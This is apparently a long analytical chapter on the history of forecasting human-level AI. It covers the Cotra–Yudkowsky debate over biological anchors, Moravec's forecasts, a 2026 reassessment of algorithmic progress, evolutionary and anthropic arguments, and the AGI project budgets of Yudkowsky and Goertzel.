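Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and don't know how far any given amount of it reduces the computing power needed. Yudkowsky was confident that available computing power would eventually reach the amount needed, since the first rises while the second falls as knowledge accumulates, but nobody can work out when from the first alone.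 He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

Yudkowsky objected to using the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject that inference because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought they would also reject the inference from computing power if they knew how brains and future AIs use computation. He wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that people who don't know how either one uses computation have no reason to expect the two to match.

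This is a good argument against matching the two quantities without giving a reason. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to give one in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He wrote that he would have taken an energy anchor seriously if AI had improved systematically as it used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought AI had followed this pattern with computation but not with electricity. That difference is real, and it makes the brain's computing power relevant evidence, but it supports only a rough match. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, an error of a few factors of ten moves the forecast by a decade or more.

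Yudkowsky also expected the brain's figure to be higher than a well-designed machine would need. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about a hundred successive steps into a quick act of perception. It compensates by running a vast number of steps in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them one after another, while a slow parallel machine cannot in general imitate a long sequence. Building a word processor from parts that run at 100 cycles a second might take a billion of them, even though word processing doesn't require that much computation. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. A commenter disputed this, arguing that cells come close to the physical limit when they copy DNA. Another correctly pointed out that energy efficiency is not the same as computational efficiency,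 which also counts against Yudkowsky's use of the energy figure.

Yudkowsky recalled that in about 2006 somebody on the internet had estimated that evolution used around 10^43 operations in total, and had concluded that AI was far off. He had thought the number predictably too high, because researchers were bound to find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution. He thought Cotra had made the same mistake with a different quantity, because researchers would find another route before her enormous training runs became affordable.

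Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, which it assumed would steadily halve the computing power needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past and found it implied that algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, so anyone with fifty times the computing power should have been able to reproduce the AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006. He did not believe this, because in 2006 there was no standard way to get better results from a neural network by using much more computing power. Cotra replied in the comments that her figures assumed a large, well-funded team with a few years to work on the problem. She thought such a team could have matched the early GPT language models a couple of years sooner with somewhat more computing power, and the Go program AlphaGo several years sooner with significantly more.

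Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, described a chess experiment that shows why they could disagree so much. With modern software, a computer could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the computing that the actual winner used. Modern hardware reduced the cost of that performance by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. Software contributed more to reaching the 2015 standard, because practically no amount of computing would bring the old program up to that level. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on whether the old methods could already do the task.

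### When Moravec expected human-level AI

The claim that the trick "never works" relies partly on Moravec's record. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec of 1988 predict human-level AI for about 2010, the year by which the real Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain. Several commenters thought Moravec had made no such prediction. The relevant section of *Mind Children* is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Christiano found a passage in which Moravec expected a machine with the necessary 10^13 operations a second to cost $10 million shortly before 2010 and only $1,000 by 2030. He thought Moravec's forecast for AI itself fell somewhere between those dates.

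Moravec's own recollections support the later date. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could link a million of Intel's new chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, while researchers developed the programs on the growing machine. By the end of the 1970s he had changed this to a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so for *Mind Children* he calculated when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough, and arrived at 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky's version is closer to Moravec's views in the 1970s than to the forecast in the book.

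Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier date look less likely. This does not explain the heading, which was already in the 1988 book. Moravec's dates did slip afterwards. In a 1995 magazine interview, preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions, he expected that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Moravec (1999), in *Rise of the Robots*, gave 2050 as the date by which robots would start to rival human intelligence. Between 1988 and 1999, his forecast slipped by about twenty-two years. That is a fair reason to doubt his precision, but none of these dates has passed, so the forecasts can't yet count as failures.

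Karnofsky defended Moravec even on Yudkowsky's reading. He thought a forecast of 2010 to 2020, made in 1988, was impressive compared with the usual assumption that nothing of the kind was close. This standard is generous, since Karnofsky's own median was 2060, 72 years after the book, which would mean Moravec had allowed less than half the time needed.

Yudkowsky also cited a rule he attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. The 2050 forecast in Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule exactly, but published forecasts in general fit it more loosely. One commenter drew a trend line through a collection of them and found a gap of more than thirty years; when he left out predictions for dates after 2100, the median was 25. In the 1995 interview, which Platt himself conducted, Moravec named a date 45 years away. The rule gives reasonable grounds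 to suspect that forecasters choose whatever date sounds respectable, but it cannot show that a particular forecast is wrong, since a thirty-year forecast made in 2000 will be right if AI arrives in 2030.

### An upper bound or a best guess

Karnofsky's main defence was that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the anchors. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training in Cotra's model, and that the model left out obstacles such as a shortage of suitable training data. He valued the model because it shows when brute-force training would become affordable. If such training would work, transformative AI should arrive by about then, through that method or a cheaper one. By 2060, he wrote, researchers would be "swimming in compute". He gave transformative AI at least a 10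 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

Adam Shimi, another commenter, objected that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the amount of computation one search needs is no guide to how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that one process can set an upper limit for another even if the two are very different. He thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. His logic is sound, and it also answers the 20-watt comparison, because an upper limit can hold even if the machine does not work like a brain. But the limit holds only if the compute-heavy method would work and the estimate of the computation it needs is not far too low. The evolution anchor is weak on the second condition because it counts the computation done inside animals but not the computation needed to simulate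 the world they lived in.

Yudkowsky doubted that the method would work. He suspected that the GPT design of the time, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably would work. Later events have favoured Karnofsky's view. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and its successors are far more capable, although their makers have added methods that were not part of the design Yudkowsky described.

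In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's opponents asked how he could call their date predictably too late while denying that it was an upper bound. He conceded that there was "some justice to that" but replied that the anchors gave very little information about the date, and that his belief that AI would probably come well before 2050 rested on other grounds. He declined to name a year and advised people to plan on no more than two years' warning. Christiano complained that "never works" means little without a better method for comparison, and Yudkowsky had not offered one.

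But the anchors had also served as more than an upper bound. Cotra recognised that routes needing less computation might bring AI sooner, so she expected her model to underestimate the probability of transformative AI in the long run. She weighed this against obstacles the model ignored and recommended reading its output as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 per cent. An upper bound on the date can't support a limit on the chance of early arrival, so he had to rely on other judgements, such as how long it would take to assemble training data and how unlikely a new approach was in the next fifteen years.

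### The 2026 reassessment

By 2026, a median of 2050 looked late to many people who followed AI. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander had left the argument open in *Biological Anchors* (2022), subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he concluded that Cotra's framework was sound but that one badly estimated input had spoiled the result.

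He relied on John Crox's review of a later version of the model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's assumptions with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, the amount of computing a project can afford multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Computing alone had grown 3.6-fold (the same number by coincidence), and algorithms had become 3.0 times as efficient each year, compared with the forecast of about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the underestimate. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

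The forecast date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, some 300 billion times more. Compute growing 10.7-fold a year would reach the anchor in eleven years, by 2031, while 3.6-fold growth would take almost twenty-one, until 2041. Cotra's date was later still because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

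Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy. The training needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI. This adjustment caused about a third of her error in this input, and the rest came from the evidence she used. Alexander's explanation for the rest is that the study measured progress on an easy, fixed task, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Christiano's chess comparison had shown the same effect.

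The mistake also made Cotra too confident. She gave dates before 2030 a probability of only about 8 per cent. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating such rates as single fixed values. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress that reflected her uncertainty, she would have given early dates more weight.

Alexander judged that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, but that the new paradigm he expected to overturn the calculation had not appeared. This gives Yudkowsky's argument too little credit. In the dialogue he wrote that even an improvement well within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it halved computing costs faster than every two years. A threefold gain in efficiency each year halves them every seven or eight months. He had also challenged the input that turned out to be wrong,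 by testing the calculation against the methods of 2006. But he had said the model should be thrown out, whereas changing one number in it removes most of the error.

A reply on LessWrong defended the more radical criticism. Its author accepted that rough guesses can be combined usefully when each is nearly right. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of about two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. But the author argued that this fails if one factor has no connection with the subject, that averaging several such guesses only hides the problem, and that the nematodes were a sign the forecast included such a factor. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the medium-horizon one is kept. In response, the author described an economist who gives a 10 per cent chance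 to the Second Coming, which ends all work, and another 10 per cent to aliens who bring limitless wealth. A prime minister who read that forecast would not trust the remaining 80 per cent, even though the two extremes cancel.

The reply is right that cancellation doesn't show whether the rest of the forecast is sound. It shows only that the worms did not distort the median. The medium-horizon figure still depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, a scaling law extrapolated far beyond the networks it was derived from, and a horizon of about nine hours, which Cotra chose as the middle of a very wide range. Alexander thought the horizon was supported by measurements from the evaluation group METR, which found that AI could by then do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures how long a task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model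 needs per lesson during training. A model may learn from short lessons and then do long tasks, as her customer-service example suggests.

The reply was less convincing in calling Yudkowsky's forecast much better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky had given no median or probabilities, only the impression that he expected AI well before 2050, so his forecast was too vague to be easily proved wrong. The two sides also disagreed about what had driven recent progress. The author pointed out that GPT-5 had used perhaps two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier version had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model does not count. Alexander thought this change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

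Correcting the growth rates does not test Cotra's other main estimate, which is how much training transformative AI needs. Alexander noted that the new date of 2030 matches current expectations, but those expectations could be wrong too. The observed rates show how fast developers are approaching 3 × 10^34 operations, but nobody will know whether transformative AI needs that many until somebody has trained such a model.

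## Estimates from evolution

Cotra's most expensive anchor was an estimate of the computing that evolution had needed to produce the human brain. The older and more popular argument from evolution involves no such estimate. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error.
2. Engineers can do what blind trial and error did, and they can also plan ahead.
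3. So engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, and doing so is probably not extremely hard.

The human brain shows that some arrangement of matter can think as people do, so human-level AI is possible. The claim that it is not very hard needs more support, because it depends on evolution's success being a sign that the problem was fairly easy.

### From natural history to a forecast

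Moravec opened his 1976 essay on computing power with a survey of clever animals, including octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants. Evolution had produced several kinds of intelligence under tight constraints, and he thought this should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976, revised 1978) explains this confidence by arguing that we should not expect to find in nature any device too hard for human technology to build, so equalling anything found there is "not an impossibly difficult task". This is plausible as a claim about what technology can eventually do, but it doesn't indicate when technology will match nature. It was false of the technology of the time, since nobody in 1978 could build a bacterium from scratch.

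Moravec expected quick results because cultural evolution is a faster search than genetic evolution. Both try many possibilities and combine the successes, but people can also exchange ideas and predict how simple experiments will turn out. He granted that genetic evolution had a massive head start. McCarthy suspected that less of that head start was relevant than it seemed, because evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, perhaps even on cells that had not yet evolved sex.

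Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, tried to measure how much faster engineering was than evolution by comparing the largest nervous systems of each period with the memories of large computers. The largest nervous systems had a few hundred neurons about 570 million years ago and a few million by 370 million years ago. Large computers had a few hundred bits of memory in 1940 and a few million by 1965. Computers seemed to gain as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so he concluded that engineers were repeating the evolution of mind about ten million times faster. But he was comparing storage, and a computer with as many bits as an animal has neurons may be unable to do anything the animal does. He expected ordinary computers to have 100 billion bits, one for each human neuron, by about 2005, but did not expect them to think like people by then.

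Moravec also used evolution to choose a method. In *Robots That Rove*, an essay from the mid-1980s, he argued that intelligence had followed from mobility in animals, so mobile robots were the most likely route to AI. McCarthy had already given a reason to doubt such inferences. He wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", so engineers may have routes that evolution could not take.

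In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the argument out more carefully. His second premise was that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He concluded that they will do so unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. He noted that critics could object that evolution had needed supernatural help, a history too complex to repeat or "an enormous amount of luck". In response, he added to both premises that evolution had worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise safer, but anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky can deny the first premise instead. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

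### The cost of repeating evolution

One way to build AI would be to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what this would cost. They allowed for 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run all of them a billion times faster than life. They put the requirement at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (Their own inputs give at least 10^34, even with only one operation a second for each neuron.)

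The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10^16 operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, they would reach 10^34 operations a second in about 120 years and 10^44 in nearly 190. A programmer could certainly avoid some of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That uncertainty is too large for the calculation to support a forecast of AI within a century.

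Shulman and Bostrom gave more attention to a version of the argument that does not depend on engineers copying evolution's method. If blind evolution could produce intelligence without great difficulty, the problem can't be extremely hard for engineers either. They pointed out that this step assumes engineers are good at finding new solutions, which needs separate support. Anyone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the argument from evolution, since engineers might then solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

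### A small genome and a short time

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million without the repetitions, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. He estimated that describing the brain's connections would take about a million times as much information, and inferred that the genome specifies processes that start out random and then organise themselves, rather than listing the connections. By 2010 his figure for the compressed genome was about 50 million bytes, and he thought a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain.

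The biologist PZ Myers attacked this reasoning in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, which appeared on Gizmodo. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome, and only wanted to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the genome is only a seed, and that the many interactions during development keep adding information.

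Kurzweil was right that the size of the genome limits how much of the brain's design the genes can hold. But genes work only inside a cell, and a brain also needs a body and years of experience. A programmer has to supply all of these or find substitutes, and that work can't be estimated from the size of the genome. A short program may also be hard to find, because nearly all of the roughly 10^120,000,000 possible files of 50 million bytes are useless.

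Another supporting argument relies on how recently people appeared. Good had used it in 1962, when he suggested that most of the work lay in building something as intelligent as a small lizard. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, supported it with population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N* individuals. For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, this is

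2 × 13.1 / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations.

Even then, the mutation has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but one that is useful only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. Yudkowsky estimated that a few hundred thousand generations separate chimpanzees and humans. In 300,000 generations, only about 340 such mutations could spread one after another, which is very few for building a complicated new organ. He was therefore not surprised that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and he compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake.

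The short time between apes and humans would be weak evidence on its own that the step was small. Competition among early humans probably depended more and more on brains, so selection for better brains may have been unusually strong in that period. The similar anatomy makes the case stronger. But even if the step from ape to human was small, it is small only for someone who starts with something like an ape's brain.

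### Planets without observers

All of this assumes that evolution's success on Earth was fairly typical. Shulman and Bostrom's main objection was that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000.

Suppose a million planets have life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely: intelligence is easy to evolve and appears on 900,000 of the planets, or it is hard to evolve and appears on ten. An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent life there would have excellent evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because the chance of finding it would be 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.00001 on the second, a ratio of 90,000 to 1.

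People did not pick Earth at random. On either hypothesis, every civilisation that looks into its own past discovers that intelligence evolved there. The probability of that discovery is therefore 1 in both cases, and the two hypotheses remain equally likely. If the hard one is true, an engineer who copied evolution's method would need to simulate, on average, a hundred thousand planets to get one success. (The objection does require a universe with enough planets for intelligence to appear somewhere. If success anywhere were very unlikely, the existence of any observers at all would be evidence that intelligence is easier than that.)

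This calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, which treats a person as a random member of the observers who exist. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also counts one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If every civilisation has the same population, the easy hypothesis has 90,000 times as many observers as the hard one, so it becomes 90,000 times as likely. This matches the astronomer's answer, so the objection no longer applies.

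Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. Under self-sampling, she first considers heads and tails equally likely. She was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so she now gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under self-indication, she first considers tails a hundred times as likely as heads, so after learning where her room is, she considers them equally likely.

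Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. The evolutionary argument holds up under self-indication, but almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even if other evidence made intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely to be hard to evolve as easy, a follower of this rule should still bet ten billion dollars to a cent that it is easy. The rule also makes it certain that infinitely many observers exist, provided there was any chance of this to begin with. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replied that the lesson was "not to mess about idly with infinity". That is a fair answer to the problem of infinite observers, but it doesn't address the bet, which involves only finite numbers.

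### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Some evidence from Earth's history is useful even under self-sampling. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every step their intelligence required in their own ancestry, but not that any of those steps happened more than once. So an ability that evolved separately in several groups of animals was probably not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems and good memories, and they sometimes use tools. Moravec described one that worked out how to pull the cork from a sunken fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of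 food out of a tube. These cases count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the first simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals.

They do not rule out luck at an earlier stage. The common ancestor already had nerve cells, which evolved only once, and it may have had other rare features that nobody has noticed. Animal intelligence might also be of a kind that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to other kinds of thinking.

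The largest gap in this evidence is at the human level. Moravec thought that individual humans were probably not the most intelligent animals, and that dolphins were as good as people at many kinds of problem. If so, something close to human intelligence has evolved more than once. McCarthy answered that humans probably are the most intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom found no other clear case of human-level ability, but they considered this weak evidence that such ability is hard to evolve, since the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following.

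The timing of evolution gives mixed results. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence appeared suspiciously late. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so people arrived after about four-fifths of the available time. Carter saw no reason to expect the time intelligence usually takes to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence usually took much less time, people would probably have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it probably takes much longer, and that it evolved on Earth in time only by luck.

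Hanson used the same facts to limit how often Earth could have been lucky. He imagined people who have one hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, some of which would take ten or a hundred hours on average. Among the few who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time to open, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. In evolution, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is proportional to *t^n*, so the share of successful planets that finish within the first 80 per cent of their time is 0.8^*n*. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, about 1 per cent for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred.

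Earth therefore probably had only a few hard steps, hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one can have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. Yudkowsky thought the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was too short for even one. Astrobiologists still use this kind of reasoning. *Children of time*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, cites studies of such steps published as late as 2021.

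The lock model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is, so a single step could still have odds of one in 10^1000. It also cannot reveal dead ends. If most planets quickly develop nervous systems of a kind that can never support human-level intelligence, the timing of evolution on the few that develop a better kind will not show that they were lucky.

### Hard for evolution, hard for engineers

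Yudkowsky thought the selection effect mattered less than it seemed, because what is hard for evolution may be easy for people. His example was the freely rotating wheel. Evolution has produced it only a handful of times, in structures as small as the molecule ATP synthase, because a half-formed wheel is rarely useful and evolution cannot work towards a finished one. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and then build it. Yudkowsky expected this kind of foresight to help in general, so designing intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, apart from evolution's head start. Even if one step in the evolution of mice was so unlikely that it made planets with mice 10^50 times rarer, engineers might manage that step easily, and they could study mice if they got stuck.

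Yudkowsky went too far in adding that a problem can't be very hard in an absolute sense if evolution solves it after 10^100 tries. Foresight helps with wheels because an engineer can see why half a wheel does not work. A good combination lock gives no such hints, so a clever burglar may need as many tries as a stupid one. Yudkowsky's own examples are mixed. Complex cells and many-celled bodies each took evolution about a billion years, while engineers have had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. But he also noted that engineers had not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, and the origin of self-reproduction is a plausible hard step.

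Yudkowsky was more confident about the last stage. He said that if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, an early human species, he would be astonished to see them need another ninety to match modern humans, because evolution took far longer to produce *erectus* than to get from there to us. Evolution's timing would be good evidence about a machine built like an *erectus* brain. But he allowed that an AI might match *erectus* at most tasks by quite different means, as chess programs had matched people at chess. In that case, engineers couldn't use the time evolution took over the final step to estimate how much work they had left.

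## Estimates in people, money and years

People who intended to build human-level AI themselves needed a budget, which they could not get from comparisons with brains or evolution. They had to list the tasks, guess how long each would take and decide whom to hire. Engineers estimate the cost of ordinary software this way, and they are often wrong even when they have built something similar before. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both published plans of this kind and sought funding for them.

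### A deadline set by nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, announced a plan to bring about the Singularity by 2010, "assuming we get started soon". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would at first be less able than a person but would keep redesigning itself until it surpassed people. He said that 2005 would be a better target than 2010.

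Neither date was a forecast. He made his forecasts in what he called CRNS time, short for "current rate, no Singularity", which is when a technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort to hurry it. He forecast AI for 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers for 2040. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, by about 2010. He had started from 2015, a date *Wired* had attributed to the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

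Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnological weapons would probably lead to a war that could wipe out humanity. He wanted a smarter-than-human mind to exist first, so that it could prevent the catastrophe. He therefore took his target date for AI from his forecast for nanotechnology, regardless of how much work AI required. In a September 1999 email, *Re: Singularity?*, he explained the difference more rudely, describing 2020 as the time AI researchers would need "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things".

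He did try to schedule the early work. He would begin with a new programming language, Flare, which might be good enough for AI development in one or two years. Meanwhile he would design the core of the AI, and a first version might do "something cool" after two or three years and have a substantial number of users after four. If that started an "AI gold rush", he thought it should be possible to do the rest in six years. The six years were what remained of ten after the first four. They had to cover nearly everything that separates a seed AI from a clever programming tool, and he considered it "pointless and unrealistic" to schedule them in detail. He called all his development times "wild guesses".

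The same gap appears in *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), his "hoped-for timeline" from October of that year. It describes hour by hour how a seed AI running on the world's spare computers would bring about the Singularity between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. on 8 January 2008. The entry for 1999 to 2007, when people would have to write the program, is "Nothing much happens."

### From an industry to a private team

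In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky thought a mind was "simply too complex" for any one project with realistic funding. A team working alone would use up its money testing a few simple algorithms and writing its own tools. He wanted to publish the core of the AI as open-source software and let an industry grow around it. Companies would adopt the software because it made programming cheaper, and their improvements would bring it closer to a seed AI. His model was the World Wide Web, where a few people wrote the basic standards and millions of others supplied the content.

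This explains why he asked for so little. He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years, enough for one programmer to work on Flare and for him to work on the AI. The money was meant to start an industry that would then do most of the work at its own expense. He never estimated the total cost. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity "given unlimited time", but he did not believe they had it.

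The plan lasted about six months. After Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete. He now planned for a private research team to design the seed AI in three stages, and thought an industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and kept the old plan in reserve in case the problem proved harder than he thought.

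By January 2001 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in about 2008, with a range that extended to 2020. Jim Fehlinger, a fellow member of the Extropians list, remembered earlier dates of 2035 and 2025 and asked what had changed. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) answered that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that the brain needs so much parallel power only because its parts are slow, an argument he repeated against Cotra twenty years later. His old figure was 10^17 operations a second, so the new one was 10^13 or 10^14, about the same as Moravec's two estimates. But needing less computing power does not make the program easier to write, so the case for a small team depended on his confidence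 in his own design.

Another member, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the development plans, the funding and the staff, and wrote, "Where is the beef?" Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The Institute would first obtain tax-exempt status, and he would work out the design in enough detail for engineers to use. Then they would raise money, hire "some number of highly intelligent engineers" and begin. He gave no durations, salaries or number of engineers, which made his budget vaguer than it had been a year before, even though his expected date was now earlier.

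In March 1999 Yudkowsky complained that reaching a Singularity "takes time, brains, and money", and that money was the scarcest of these. After founding the Institute, he said he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity by 2005 if someone gave him "a hundred million dollars a year". The Institute hoped to finish in about 2008, so he was in effect offering to save three years for several hundred million dollars. He did not say what he would spend it on. In a later comment he put the Institute's funding at less than a million dollars a year.

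Yudkowsky has since disowned these writings. He told readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and was doubtful about his work from 2002 and 2003 as well. He says that at the time he wanted a superintelligence of any kind as quickly as possible and gave no thought to making it friendly. It would be unfair to present the 2010 target as his mature opinion, but it can fairly be used as evidence of how well a gifted and confident person could estimate this kind of work.

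People still argue about what Yudkowsky's early record implies. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his technological forecasts, argues that many readers give his views on AI too much weight. A defender replied that around 2000 general AI was a neglected field in which few able people were trying anything new, so an outsider could reasonably hope to make a lot of progress quickly. Neglect is a good reason to expect that a newcomer could improve on existing work, but the 2008 date depended on how much work remained, which can't be inferred from neglect.

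### The price of a toddler

Goertzel gave a much more specific budget. In 2010 he finished a 900-page book with colleagues about CogPrime, a design for human-level AI that they were building in an open-source project called OpenCog. People often asked him whether it would take an "AGI Manhattan Project" to make really fast progress, and he answered by listing the smallest team he thought could do it.

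| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Programming the AI | 10 |
| Making it run efficiently on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Building a virtual world for it to live in | 5 |
| System administration, testing, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |

He allowed $130,000 a year for each person, including overheads:

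33 × $130,000 = $4.29 million a year.

Including computers and an office, he rounded this up to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He estimated that the total would be perhaps $35 million in Silicon Valley and as little as $10 million in Brazil or China, with mostly local staff in some roles. He also thought the work might take only three years or as many as seven or eight, which at $5 million a year gives a range of $15 million to $40 million.

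For this money he expected an "AGI toddler", a program controlling a robot or an animated figure that could respond sensibly to a request such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks." He and his colleagues would then teach and study it. A toddler can't do all the mental work an adult can, so the $25 million estimate did not cover human-level AI in the sense used here. He thought the step from the toddler to a machine scientist "may not end up taking a hell of a lot longer", but he gave no figure for it. Human toddlers grow up because they inherit brains that develop into adult ones. A program that is as good as a toddler with blocks may lack this capacity to develop, which Turing's plan for a child machine also depended on.

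In a 2008 comment on one of Yudkowsky's essays, Goertzel said he thought it reasonably likely that the same design could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. He considered $10 million a year for a decade ample, and hoped that $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" within three years. The total could therefore range from $4.5 million to $100 million. If he meant an adult mind in 2008, he had become much less ambitious by 2010, but he may have meant a toddler both times, since he called the toddler "human-level" too.

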